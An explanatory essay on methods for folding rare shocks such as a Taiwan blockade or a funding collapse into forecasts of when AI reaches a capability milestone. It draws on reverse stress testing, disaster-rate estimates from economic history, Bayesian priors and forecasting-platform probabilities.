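An extension of the running example, with illustrative numbers, shows what this formula does. Let x₁ be a shock to chip supply and x₂ a shock to funding, each in units of its own standard deviation, with zero as the baseline. Suppose each unit delays progress by six months. A two-year delay then requires x₁ + x₂ = 4.

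If the two shocks are independent, the formula divides the total evenly, so the design point is (2, 2), with each shock causing a year of delay. A supply shock of 4 with normal funding would cause the same total delay, but its density is about 55 times lower. The sum x₁ + x₂ has a standard deviation of √2, so failure begins 4/√2 = 2.83 standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of 0.23 per cent.

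Now suppose the shocks have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because a blockade would frighten investors. The probability of failure rises to 1.75 per cent, more than seven times as high, but the design point stays at (2, 2), so someone who saw only the design point would miss the increase.

In the third case, the shocks are independent again, but the standard deviation of the supply shock is doubled. The design point moves to (3.2, 0.8), so supply causes 19 of the 24 months of delay, and the probability of failure is 3.7 per cent. All three cases use the same takeoff model and differ only in their assumptions about the shocks.

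The normal distribution is an assumption, and it makes very large shocks extremely rare. The last two rows of the table replace it with heavier-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are more common, while keeping both standard deviations at 1.

| Assumption about the shocks | Most probable breaking scenario (supply, funding) | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | (2, 2) | 0.23% |
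| Normal, correlation of 0.8 | (2, 2) | 1.75% |
| Normal, independent, supply twice as variable | (3.2, 0.8) | 3.7% |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | every split from (4, 0) to (0, 4) equally | 0.67% |
| Student t with 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails), independent | (3.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 3.7) | 0.75% |

With exponential tails, each extra unit of a shock makes it rarer by the same factor. Every way of dividing the 4 units between the two variables is therefore equally likely, and there is no single design point. With the heavy tails of the Student t distribution, the forecast is most likely to break because of one very large shock while the other variable stays close to its usual value. A government would prepare for a moderate chip shortage during a moderate slump if it trusted the first row, but for a single disaster if it trusted the last. Wars and crashes may well have heavy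 tails, but there are too few recorded AI supply shocks to choose between the rows.

### A design point for geopolitical shocks

Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, propose a design point for tests like the ECB's. A scenario in their framework combines one number for geopolitical tension with several economic variables, such as growth and interest rates. A credit model turns each scenario into defaults, losses and finally a capital ratio. An optimiser then looks for the most probable scenario in which tension rises and the ratio falls to the failure threshold. (One formula in the paper sets this threshold at 97 per cent of the starting ratio. For a bank at 13 per cent, that is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, far less than the 3 points the ECB required, so a bank using the method would need to correct it.)

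The search needs a reference distribution, which describes how likely different levels of geopolitical tension are and how the economy usually moves with them. Hurlin and colleagues suggest measuring tension with an index that counts newspaper articles about wars, terrorism and military threats, and estimating the rest of the distribution from historical data. A takeoff forecaster could use the same index, but would also need to know how the supply of AI chips and the funding of AI companies respond when tension rises sharply. Both have grown through almost the whole period with good data.

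The framework also gives each scenario a plausibility score, the probability of a shock at least as far from the baseline in any direction. At the design point (2, 2) with independent normal shocks, the score is 1.8 per cent. That is about eight times the probability of failure, because the score also counts equally extreme shocks that do no harm, such as a surplus of both chips and money. The score also depends on the number of variables, so adding a third, irrelevant variable and leaving it at its baseline value raises the score to 4.6 per cent, although the scenario is the same. Breuer and colleagues found this kind of problem in older methods. In their example, two managers stressed the same bonds, but one described interest rates in more detail, using 310 variables instead of 150. With the same probability limit, the more detailed model gave a maximum loss 1.4 times as large. Breuer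 and colleagues avoid this by setting the limit on the distance itself.

A more useful idea in the framework is a ladder of geopolitical intensity. For each level of tension, the analyst finds the most plausible economic conditions that would still cause failure. In the two-shock example, with normal shocks and a correlation of 0.8, the ladder might look like this:

| Supply shock | Funding shock needed to break the forecast | Average funding shock at this level | Chance that the forecast breaks |
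|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 99% |

A policymaker can read this without knowing how likely a blockade is. A supply shock of 1 is nearly harmless, while one of 3 almost certainly breaks the forecast, because the funding shock that usually comes with it is more than enough. The analyst doesn't need the probability of the supply shock either, but does need its correlation with the funding shock.

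### Shocks larger than any in the data

Banks have far more data than takeoff forecasters, and they still find it hard to fit these distributions. In *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, Zhou and Nolde (2024) had 3,078 daily observations of exchange rates but put limited data first on their list of difficulties, because such a history may contain none of the extreme losses a bank cares about. The method of Glasserman and colleagues starts by averaging the past cases in which the loss exceeded the threshold, so it needs some cases of that size. In one version of Sparviero and Viola's method, the scenario is the average of the past days on which one price moved by about the chosen amount, so that version could not produce a scenario for a year without new AI chips, which has no past examples.

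Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, tries to get around this by stretching the milder shocks that have occurred. The largest shock in each observation is multiplied by a chosen factor s, and the smaller ones by less:

new zⱼ = zⱼ · s^κⱼ, where κⱼ = log(1 + zⱼ) / log(1 + largest z)

With s = 2, an observation of (3, 1) becomes (6, 1.4). The analyst stretches every observation this way and keeps those that now exceed the failure threshold. Under Deo's assumptions, stretching does not change the most likely ways of reaching a large loss.

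Deo tested the method on simulated networks of insurers and banks, where the right answer was known. In one test, the threshold was a loss that occurred once in 1,000 cases, and the method had at most 1,000 observations. Its estimate came close to the true distribution of large losses. A common alternative, the Gaussian copula, produced no losses of that size in 100,000 attempts.

This is an improvement for anyone with a few hundred observations, but it still depends on assumptions about the tails. Each shock must have fairly light tails, which excludes the Student t distribution in the last row of the first table. The way shocks combine must follow a regular pattern far into the tail, and very large losses must grow in a regular way with the shocks. The delay rule for takeoff breaks this last condition, because extending a mild squeeze from ten years to twenty does not further delay a milestone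 that AI reaches after three years.

The bigger problem for takeoff is that stretching a shock only produces a larger shock of the same kind. Stretching the memory shortage of 2026 could produce a much worse memory shortage, but not a war.

### Precedents and causal chains

An analyst without a credible probability distribution can still reject absurd scenarios and give reasons for keeping others. The simplest reason to keep a scenario is that something similar has already happened. The Soviet blockade of West Berlin lasted almost eleven months in 1948 and 1949, and the Allied blockade of Germany lasted from 1914 to 1919, so a two-year blockade of Taiwan would be within the range of past durations. These durations are not evidence of how often such blockades begin, which is a question about shock rates.

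Precedents work best for separate parts of a scenario. Some past blockades lasted for years, for example, but none was of an island that packages nearly all the world's AI chips. McNeil notes that historical scenarios miss the risks of new products and are often not severe enough, and both weaknesses apply here. An analyst should therefore treat a precedent as a reason to keep a scenario, but should not drop a scenario just because it lacks one.

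For the parts without precedent, the analyst can write out a causal chain and have specialists check each link. For a two-year halt in compute growth, the chain might be:

1. China blockades Taiwan, and advanced packaging there stops.
2. Factories elsewhere need at least two years to replace it.
3. AI companies cannot get enough extra compute from other owners.
4. Research on existing chips cannot make up for the missing growth.

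A specialist in chip manufacturing might object that rivals could catch up with TSMC in under two years. The third link fails if other owners are willing to sell. The chain would be stronger if fighting also damaged the factories. Even if the exercise doesn't produce a single probability, it shows which facts the scenario depends on and whom to ask about them.

The links also have to be compatible with each other. Analysts can check them in pairs and discard any scenario that contains a contradiction. For example, a collapse in AI funding does not fit well with a bidding war for scarce chips, unless the bidders are governments.

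A vague claim that "chip supply might fail" must be at least as probable as any detailed account of how it fails, though the detailed account often feels more likely. If each of the four links in the chain has an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain has only a 41 per cent chance. But a weak link in one chain is not enough reason to dismiss the halt, because a different chain could produce it.

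The choice of experts also affects which shocks are judged plausible. McNeil notes that before the 2008 crisis it was hard to get senior managers to accept extreme scenarios. Executives of AI companies could be similarly reluctant to call a funding collapse plausible, and military planners might be too ready to believe in a war. Asking people from both groups to criticise the same chain should help, particularly if they write down their objections before discussing them.

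### Several scenarios instead of one

When several scenarios are about equally plausible, publishing only the top one makes the ranking look more certain than it is. Glasserman and colleagues warn that relying on a single scenario, even the most likely one, can mislead. In the first case of the two-shock example, any pair of supply and funding shocks that totals 4 units is at least half as probable as the design point if the supply shock is between about 1.2 and 2.8.

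The alternatives can also differ completely. In one of Zhou and Nolde's portfolios, large losses sometimes came when the Canadian dollar rose and sometimes when it fell. The losses with a falling dollar appeared mostly in the winter of 2015–16 and again from March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. A search for the single most likely scenario would have found only one of these patterns, so Zhou and Nolde separate the two and search each one.

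Hurlin and colleagues recommend a list of scenarios, typically 5 to 12. To build it, they generate many breaking scenarios that are nearly as probable as the design point. They start the list with the design point, then repeatedly add the scenario that differs most from those already listed, so that the list isn't filled with slight variations on one shock, such as a blockade.

Their first step needs a probability distribution, but a forecaster can use expert judgement instead and keep the second step. Experts would remove the scenarios they find implausible, and the analyst would choose a few very different ones from the rest. In the running example, these could include a war that stops compute growth for two years, a slump that halves that growth for four years, and a slump followed by a shorter blockade and a ban on new data centres. Nobody would have to judge which of the three is most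 likely.

### Distance from the baseline

Another option is to rank shocks by how far they lie from the baseline. Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, developed a method of this kind called info-gap decision theory for cases where probabilities are unknown. The analyst starts with a best estimate and considers every scenario within some distance α of it. The analyst then increases α until one of the scenarios causes failure:

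robustness = the largest α for which no scenario within α of the estimate causes failure

If both shocks in the two-shock example can range up to α, the worst case is α + α. This reaches 4 when α = 2, so the robustness is 2 and the first scenario to cause failure is (2, 2). If the analyst considers supply twice as uncertain as funding and lets it range up to 2α, the robustness falls to 1.33 and the forecast first fails at (2.7, 1.3). The analyst has to decide how to compare a unit of one shock with a unit of the other, even though the method requires no probabilities. That decision has much the same effect as doubling the standard deviation did in the first table.

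Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician in Melbourne, has criticised info-gap analysis for years. His main objection is that it only measures how far one can move from the best estimate before something fails, and under severe uncertainty that estimate may be badly wrong. A forecast could look very robust around the estimate and still fail almost everywhere else, including at the true values. He also argues that info-gap is a version of the much older maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst case.

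Ben-Haim replies that the method doesn't assume the estimate is good. Robustness measures how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable, and α has no upper limit, so the analysis isn't confined to values near the estimate. He also distinguishes the method from maximin, which requires the analyst to know how bad the worst case could be.

The reply is a fair description of what robustness means, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Although α can in principle grow without limit, the calculation stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond that point affects the answer. If the estimate is poor, knowing how far it is from the nearest failure may not help much.

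In the running example, the result depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose the distance is the share of compute growth that disappears permanently, and failure is again a two-year delay. With the milestone 28 months away, the forecast can withstand a loss of up to 46 per cent. If the horizon instead doubles every seven months, as the older trend suggested, the milestone is 49 months away and the limit is only 33 per cent. A doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo and Lifland used until early 2026, gives a limit of 38 per cent. An analyst can deal with part of Sniedovich's objection by repeating the calculation from several starting points in this way.

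A shock can also be close to the baseline and still be unlikely. Permanently halving compute growth is a smaller departure from the baseline than stopping it for two years, and either shock breaks the forecast. But a war could plausibly stop growth for two years, while it is hard to think of an event that would halve it permanently.

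## Giving shocks a probability instead

A government deciding whether to pay for spare chip-packaging plants needs to know how likely a blockade is, and it can't learn that from either kind of stress test. The usual approach is to give each shock a rate, or annual probability. Insurers have long priced earthquake and storm cover this way. As Naik reports in *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models* (2026), companies that model natural catastrophes now offer similar estimates for wars.

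### From a rate to a delay

The simplest model assumes that a shock is equally likely to begin at any moment. Divide t years into n short intervals. The chance of a shock in each interval is about rate × t/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − rate × t/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rate × t), and therefore

chance of at least one shock in t years = 1 − exp(−rate × t)

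In the running example, the milestone is 28 months (2.3 years) away. Suppose the only possible shock stops all growth in compute for two years. If it begins at any time before AI reaches the milestone, it delays the milestone by two years. If we count at most one such shock, the mean delay is the chance of a shock multiplied by 24 months. The rates in the table are illustrative.

| Shock rate (per year) | Chance of a shock before the milestone | Mean delay | Median arrival (months from now) | 90th percentile (months from now) |
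|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 17 days | 28 | 28 |
| 3% | 6.8% | 1.6 months | 28 | 28 |
| 10% | 21% | 5.0 months | 28 | 52 |
| 30% | 50.3% | 12.1 months | 52 | 52 |

The mean delay of 17 days is an average of two possible outcomes, no delay and a two-year delay, so it is not itself a possible outcome. The median does not move until a shock is more likely than not, which requires a shock rate of about 30 per cent a year.

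That last result depends on a fixed baseline date. If the baseline date were equally likely to fall anywhere between 16 and 40 months from now, a rate of 10 per cent would move the median from 28 months to 30.6, and a rate of 1 per cent would move it by about a week. Either way, a forecaster who publishes only a median can add a fairly serious risk of war and readers will hardly notice.

### Rates from economic history

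Economists have put a lot of work into estimating how often rare disasters happen, originally to explain share prices. Between 1889 and 1978, American shares returned about 7 per cent a year after inflation, while safe government debt returned 0.8 per cent. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that a standard economic model could explain only about a third of a percentage point of that gap.

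Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, proposed that investors demand the extra return on stocks because they fear a crash, and that the returns look too generous only because the worst crashes did not happen. He tried many combinations of crash probability and investors' dislike of risk and kept the ones that reproduced American returns, rather than counting crashes in the historical record. For a crash that halves output, annual probabilities between 0.08 and 0.3 per cent gave close matches. A crash that cuts consumption by a quarter needs a probability of 1 to 1.4 per cent, while 0.01 per cent is enough for one that wipes out nearly all output. Mehra and Prescott replied, in a paper with almost the same title, *The equity risk premium* (1988), that they did not consider this a solution.

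Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, thought that most economists were sceptical because Rietz's disasters seemed too frequent and too large to be realistic, so he went and counted. He defined a disaster as a fall of at least 15 per cent in real GDP per head, and looked at 35 countries over the twentieth century. A fall that lasted for several years of war counted as one disaster. He left out five falls that came straight after the world wars, because they mostly reflected governments cutting military spending. That left 60 disasters:

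60 ÷ (35 countries × 100 years) = 1.7 per cent a year

Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, repeated the count with better data. Some of the older GDP figures for crisis years were guesses; the standard source, for instance, had assumed that Belgium's output moved in step with France's during both world wars. They also lowered the threshold to 10 per cent, started in 1870, and counted falls in consumer spending as well as in GDP. They divided the number of disasters by the number of normal years, since a country already in a disaster can't enter one. For GDP, 152 disasters and 4,123 normal years gave a probability of 3.7 per cent a year. The average disaster lasted about three and a half years and cut GDP by 21 per cent.

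| What counts as a disaster | Sample | Rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per head falls by at least 15% (Barro) | 35 countries, twentieth century | 1.7% |
| A global shock: either world war or the Great Depression (Barro) | The world, twentieth century | 3% |
| GDP per head falls by at least 10% (Barro and Ursúa) | 36 countries, 1870–2006 | 3.7% |
| The same, but by at least 15% | The same | 1.9% |
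| Consumer spending per head falls by at least 10% (Barro and Ursúa) | 24 countries, 1870–2006 | 3.6% |
| The same, but by at least 15% | The same | 2.2% |

Lowering the threshold from 15 to 10 per cent nearly doubles the rate for GDP. Either threshold is acceptable, but a rate means little unless the reader knows what it counts. For a takeoff forecast, "a serious interruption to chip supply" and "no growth in compute for two years" would have very different rates. Neither corresponds to a fall in GDP, which can rise during a major shock, as American output did strongly during the Second World War.

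The rate may also have changed. Barro and Ursúa's calculation assumes that it was the same in every country and every year, yet they found only nine consumption crises in the rich OECD countries after the Second World War, four of them in Iceland. An estimate based only on those countries and decades would be much lower. It is hard to tell whether that would be because crises had become less likely or because those countries had been lucky for sixty years.

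### Disasters as "dark matter"

Another problem with Rietz's method is that he inferred the rate from the same share prices he wanted to explain. Chen, Dou and Kogan (2019), in *Measuring “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models*, compare such rates to dark matter in cosmology, which nobody has observed directly but which the theory needs to fit the observations.

They compared four versions of a rare-disaster model with American data on consumption and share returns from 1929 to 2011. The versions make different assumptions about the size of disasters and investors' dislike of risk, but all four explain the average return on shares, and the consumption data can't rule out any of them at the usual 95 per cent level. The annual probabilities of a disaster are 0.07, 0.31, 1.81 and 3.96 per cent, so the highest is more than fifty times the lowest.

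Chen and his colleagues also measure how much a model relies on dark matter by calculating how many times more consumption data an economist would need to estimate the rate and size of disasters as precisely as they seem to be estimated from share prices. The version with a rate of 1.81 per cent and small disasters would need 1.5 times as much data. The version with a rate of 3.96 per cent would need 74 times as much, or roughly 6,000 years of data, and the version with a rate of 0.31 per cent and very large disasters would need about 18,000 times as much. When this multiple is high, statistical tests are unlikely to show that the model is wrong, and the model tends to fit new data badly.

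The criticism applies fully to Rietz but only partly to Barro, whose 60 disasters anyone can look up and dispute one by one. Barro makes up for the shortage of American disasters by adding those of 34 other countries, which requires assuming that all 35 face the same risk. A takeoff forecaster who tried to infer the chance of a war from TSMC's share price would have the same problem as Rietz. A low price could mean that investors think war is likely, or that they think it is unlikely but would destroy the company.

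Letting the disaster rate vary over time is more realistic, but it doesn't help much with this problem. Chen and colleagues did this in a second model and found that the conclusions were especially sensitive to how long a rise in the rate lasts. The data contain very little direct evidence about that.

### Seventy-five years without a war

China has neither invaded nor fully blockaded Taiwan's main island in the roughly 75 years since the end of the Chinese civil war. Dividing zero events by 75 years gives an annual rate of zero, which isn't a credible estimate from such a short record.

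A Bayesian statistician deals with this by starting from a prior, a distribution describing what they believe about the rate before looking at the record. The Jeffreys prior is a common choice for someone who wants to assume as little as possible. It gives each possible shock rate a weight proportional to 1/√rate. The reason for this formula is that it leads to the same conclusions whether the statistician describes the risk by the rate of shocks or by the average number of years between them. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely doesn't have this property.

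In practice, the Jeffreys prior adds half an event to the record:

mean rate = (number of events + ½) ÷ years

With no events in 75 years, the mean estimate of the rate is 0.5 ÷ 75, or 0.67 per cent a year. If the assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is between 0.00065 and 3.3 per cent a year. The upper end of that range is about 5,000 times the lower end. In the running example, if every war caused a two-year stop, the mean delay would be 16 minutes at the lower end and 55 days at the upper end.

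The lower end of the interval depends almost entirely on the prior. If the analyst treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, the interval becomes 0.034 to 4.9 per cent and the mean doubles to 1.3 per cent. This raises the lower end about fiftyfold but the upper end by only half. Seventy-five years without an event are therefore decent evidence against a high rate, at least if the rate was constant, but they can't establish how low the rate is.

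Longer records can be less informative than they look. If Barro's 60 disasters were independent, the same method would put his rate between 1.3 and 2.2 per cent. But 47 of them belong to the two world wars and the Great Depression. An analyst interested in worldwide shocks has only those three events in a hundred years, which give an interval of 0.8 to 8 per cent. The loss of Taiwan's chip factories would be a worldwide shock, so the wider interval better reflects how precisely such a record can estimate its probability.

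### What forecasters think about Taiwan

Forecasters can use information that a count of past wars leaves out, such as China's military build-up or a purge of its generals. Several platforms collect forecasters' estimates.

The question with the most participants is Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, and 886 users had taken part in this question by November 2025. According to a comment on Manifold, another platform, the question counts an invasion if China sends at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule. The forecast for 2028, which appears to mean before the start of that year, was 20 per cent in July 2025, 15 per cent in October and 10 per cent by mid-November.

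Metaculus users also answered the question "Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before the following years?" In November 2025 they put the chance at 40 per cent before 2030 and 70 per cent before 2035, but only 90 people had taken part.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) covers a broader event over a shorter period. It asks whether China's military will "invade, blockade, or attack the main island of Taiwan in the next six months". The consensus was 1 per cent in mid-December 2025, down about a percentage point from late November, and it was still 1 per cent a few days later.

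The most recent of these figures comes from Manifold's *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027*, a very small play-money market that excludes blockades. It stood at 7 per cent in May 2026. The comment section of the other Manifold market includes an undated estimate from the forecasting group Sentinel, whose forecasters gave a 43 per cent chance that China would attempt an invasion by 2030, with a range from 20 to 70 per cent.

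These numbers cover different periods, so they are easier to compare as annual rates. Solving the formula above for the rate gives

rate = −ln(1 − probability) ÷ years

| Event | Date of forecast | Probability | Equivalent rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion before 2028 (Metaculus) | July 2025 | 20% | 9% |
| The same | October 2025 | 15% | 7% |
| The same | November 2025 | 10% | 5% |
| Blockade before 2030 (casens' page on Metaculus) | November 2025 | 40% | 12% |
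| Invasion, blockade or attack within six months (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | December 2025 | 1% | 2% |
| Invasion before 2027 (Manifold) | May 2026 | 7% | 11% |

The rates run from 2 to 12 per cent. RAND's question covers almost everything the others cover, so it should have the highest rate, but it has the lowest. Timing may explain part of this, since forecasters could reasonably think the next six months are safer than the years after. The participants also differ, and small play-money markets tend to overprice unlikely events because traders gain little by correcting the prices. Still, a sixfold gap is large for forecasts made within a few weeks of each other.

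The forecasters don't seem to believe in a constant rate either. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an invasion a 5 per cent chance by 2026, 20 per cent by 2028, 30 per cent by 2030 and 41 per cent by 2035. Those figures imply a rate of about 9 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027, 7 per cent in the next two years and 3 per cent in the early 2030s. An analyst can put a changing rate into the formula by replacing rate × t with the sum of the rates for each year.

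Experts on China often prefer not to give a probability. In a March analysis, the Estonian defence institute ICDS (2026) called an attack unlikely for now, because purges have left China's leader Xi Jinping and one general in charge of the whole military command. But it added that Xi may have dismissed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an immediate attack was infeasible. The same purge could therefore justify either a lower or a higher estimate.

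### What a probability adds

Assigning probabilities to shocks produces a complete forecast. With a 10 per cent rate, the forecaster in the running example can report a 79 per cent chance that AI reaches the milestone in 28 months and a 21 per cent chance that it takes 52. Someone planning for the milestone can use that directly. Given only two dates, one with a war and one without, they would have to guess how likely each was. An analyst also needs a probability distribution over shocks to find a design point.

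Shock probabilities also let an analyst compare different shocks. Suppose, for illustration, that a two-year stop in compute growth has a rate of 3 per cent a year, and a funding collapse that halves growth for three years has a rate of 10 per cent a year. The stop delays the milestone by two years and the collapse by at most 18 months, so a stress test makes the stop look worse. But over the 28 months to the milestone, the mean delay is 1.6 months from the stop and 2.6 months from the collapse, because the collapse is much more likely. If the shocks are independent, the analyst can add their rates to get 13 per cent a year, which means a 26 per cent chance of at least one shock before the milestone.

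New evidence can change a probability by a definite amount. Barro and Ursúa (2009), in *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, found that after a stock-market crash the chance of a minor depression is 31 per cent and of a major one 10 per cent. A forecaster worried about AI funding could therefore raise the rate sharply after a crash. With the Jeffreys prior, one blockade in the coming year would raise the mean rate for Taiwan from 0.67 to 2 per cent, while ten more quiet years would lower it only to 0.59 per cent. Stress tests have no equivalent rule for updating, though an analyst can rewrite the scenarios.

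Finally, events can show that a probability was bad. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. RAND's six months passed without an attack, so a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001, and one of 10 per cent would score 0.01.

One quiet half-year is very weak evidence that the first forecaster was better. Even ten quiet years would favour a rate of 1 per cent over one of 10 per cent by only about 2.5 to 1. Scoring works better across many questions. If a forecaster gives 10 per cent to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten should happen. A good record on coups and border wars is some reason to trust a forecaster on Taiwan.

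Commercial models need the same scrutiny. Naik reports that the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft has a new index that estimates each country's chance of war over the next 12 months. The company, which sells the index, tested it after war began in Iran and says it would have shown a 66 per cent chance of war there in early January 2026, about a month and a half before the war. Another of its models correctly predicted six of seven government collapses, but that figure leaves out false alarms, and a model that predicted a collapse everywhere would have got all seven.

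### Is a rough probability better than none?

The main objection to giving shocks a probability is deep uncertainty. Krishan Sharma, who manages model risk at Citigroup, told Naik that a blockade "doesn't behave like a standard-deviation move in a normal distribution" and instead changes the whole distribution. This is a good reason not to treat a blockade as an unusually bad month for trade, but a weaker reason to reject shock rates, since using a shock rate means modeling the blockade as a separate event with its own effects. The harder problem is that nobody knows how often to expect a blockade.

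Defenders of probabilities reply that even a rough estimate is informative. Hardly anyone thinks a war over Taiwan has a 90 per cent chance of starting this year, or a one in a billion chance, and a forecast should reflect that. People also have to act even when forecasters give no number. A company that builds all its plans around the baseline date is acting as if the chance of a shock were close to zero, whether or not it has thought about it.

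The estimates for Taiwan allow a test of this reply. To begin with, suppose that any conflict would stop compute growth for two years.

Rough estimates of the chance of war are good enough for the median. The record of 75 quiet years implies a rate of at most about 3.3 per cent a year, and the platforms' estimates go up to 12 per cent. Even at 12 per cent, the chance of a war before the milestone is only about 24 per cent, so the median stays at 28 months under every estimate here. If the baseline date is uncertain, the median moves by about three months at most.

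Estimates of the shock rate aren't good enough to settle the 90th percentile, which jumps from 28 months to 52 once the chance of a shock passes 10 per cent. That corresponds to a rate of 4.5 per cent a year. RAND's 2 per cent and the whole interval from the historical record are below that rate, while all the Metaculus and Manifold rates are above it. A planner who wants a date that AI will meet with 90 per cent probability would therefore get answers two years apart, depending on which estimate they use. The mean delay is about one month at RAND's rate and six months at the rate for a blockade, so the estimates show only that it is neither trivial nor enormous.

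The assumption that every conflict would cause a two-year stop matters as much as the rate of conflict. China could land troops and fail within a week, or run a blockade that lets chips through. If only one conflict in four led to a two-year stop (an illustrative figure), the rates for the stop would be a quarter as high, from 0.5 to 3 per cent a year. All of them would be below the 4.5 per cent threshold, and the 90th percentile would stay at 28 months whichever platform was right.

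None of the platforms' questions ask about that fraction. People who know how long it takes to rebuild a packaging plant could probably narrow it down more easily than anyone could the chance of war. Instead of choosing a rate, a planner could also work out how high it would have to be for a given precaution to be worth its cost.

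## Choosing a method and using its results

A forecaster who publishes a single distribution of dates has to give shocks a probability, because it affects how much of the distribution falls on late dates. An AI company does not need a probability to plan for an interruption to its chip supply. It knows from a stress test that a year without new chips would put it up to a year behind, and its plan for that case is the same whether the chance of a blockade is 1 per cent or 10. It needs a probability only to decide how much to spend on preparing.

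| Question | Method | Does it need the probability of a shock? |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI reach the milestone, allowing for shocks? | Baseline plus shock rates | Yes |
| What is the most probable way for the forecast to fail? | Reverse stress test with a design point | Yes, a whole distribution |
| What should we do if this shock happens? | Stress test | No |
| Which event or assumption would break the forecast most easily? | Reverse stress test | No |
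| Is this precaution worth its cost? | Stress test plus a break-even probability | Only whether it lies above or below one number |
| Which plan holds up best across many shocks? | Robust decision making | Only if the choice of plan depends on it |

Bankers and climate researchers argued about whether scenarios need probabilities long before anyone built a takeoff model. Some thought a scenario without a probability was useless for decisions, and others thought any probability for one would be made up.

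### Putting stress scenarios into the risk model

Berkowitz (1999), in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing*, argued for assigning probabilities to stress scenarios. A bank's ordinary risk model draws changes in share prices, interest rates and so on from a distribution, usually one based on the past, and calculates how each draw would affect the bank's investments. A stress test repeats the calculation with a much harsher distribution. The bank then has two forecasts and no rule for combining them, a situation Berkowitz called a "statistical purgatory". A scenario that would bankrupt the bank might be too improbable to matter, and Berkowitz had heard that some firms ignored their stress tests for this reason.

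His remedy was to give the stress scenario a probability α, by judgement if necessary. The model then draws from the stress scenario with probability α and otherwise from the ordinary distribution. For takeoff, this gives the same kind of forecast as a shock rate, with some probability on the baseline date and the rest on the delayed one.

Berkowitz thought that having to write down a probability would discipline risk managers, and that they could check a single combined forecast against later results. Writing down a probability also disciplines takeoff forecasters, but they mostly can't check their forecasts this way. A bank makes a profit or loss every trading day, so after a few years it can tell whether bad days are about as rare as its model implied, whereas AI will reach the 2,000-hour milestone only once.

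Berkowitz also claimed, too strongly, that nobody can act on a stress test without probabilities. The Fed now sets banks' capital buffers using a scenario to which it gives no probability. The San Francisco Fed's *Stress Tests* (2005) treats such tests as a complement to risk models, which don't readily capture rare but costly events. But Berkowitz was partly right, because without a probability the Fed can't show that the extra safety is worth what the buffers cost.

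To find the probabilities, Rebonato (2010) proposed in *A Bayesian Approach to Stress Testing and Scenario Analysis* that the risk manager draw a simple diagram of what causes what, then estimate the chance of each event given its causes, if any. Rebonato (2015) adds that people naturally think in causes, and that a description based only on correlations leaves out this causal knowledge.

For takeoff, the estimates might look like this. The numbers are illustrative and cover the 28 months to the milestone:

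- The chance of a blockade of Taiwan is 10 per cent.
- If there is a blockade, the chance that compute growth stops for two years is 25 per cent.
- If growth stops, the chance that AI funding collapses is 60 per cent. Otherwise it is 10 per cent.

The chance of a two-year stop is then 2.5 per cent, the chance of a funding collapse is 11.25 per cent, and the chance of both is 1.5 per cent. If the analyst had treated the two events as independent, the chance of both would have been 0.28 per cent, less than a fifth as high.

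As with a causal chain, a different specialist can judge each estimate. The first estimate is the weak point. If the chance of a blockade is really 2 per cent, a fifth of the estimate, the chance of a stop also falls to a fifth of its estimated value, however good the other estimates are.

### The quarrel over climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century. It refused to say how likely any of them was. Annual emissions in 2100 were 30 billion tonnes of carbon in one prominent scenario and 5.2 billion in another. The developers described the six main scenarios as "equally sound" but said this did not mean they were equally likely.

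Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in 2001 that policymakers need experts' probabilities to manage risks, and would invent their own if the experts gave none. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, answered in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that scientists should study all potential outcomes rather than try to guess which is most likely.

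As Schneider predicted, many later users counted scenarios or treated every value in the range as equally likely, according to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review by the US Climate Change Science Program. The same could easily happen with takeoff forecasts. Suppose a forecaster publishes four scenarios without probabilities: no shock, a war, a funding slump and a ban on new data centres. A reader who counts them would conclude that the chance of a shock is 75 per cent, which is probably far above the forecaster's own estimate.

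The defenders of unweighted scenarios also had reasons that apply to takeoff. One was that nobody can say exactly where one complex scenario ends and the next begins. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), contains five stories about AI that are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each. Probabilities for stories like these wouldn't have to add up to 100 per cent, so they would be hard to interpret.

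Another reason was that a published forecast can change the behaviour it describes. *Global-Change Scenarios* doubts that this matters much for world emissions, because the forecast would have to influence its users strongly and they would have to influence emissions strongly. The worry is more serious for Taiwan, because a few people in Beijing and Washington make the decisions. A report that a blockade would end America's lead in AI might encourage Beijing to impose one and Washington to build packaging plants at home. But the report could have these effects with or without a probability, so this is an argument about whether to publish the scenario at all.

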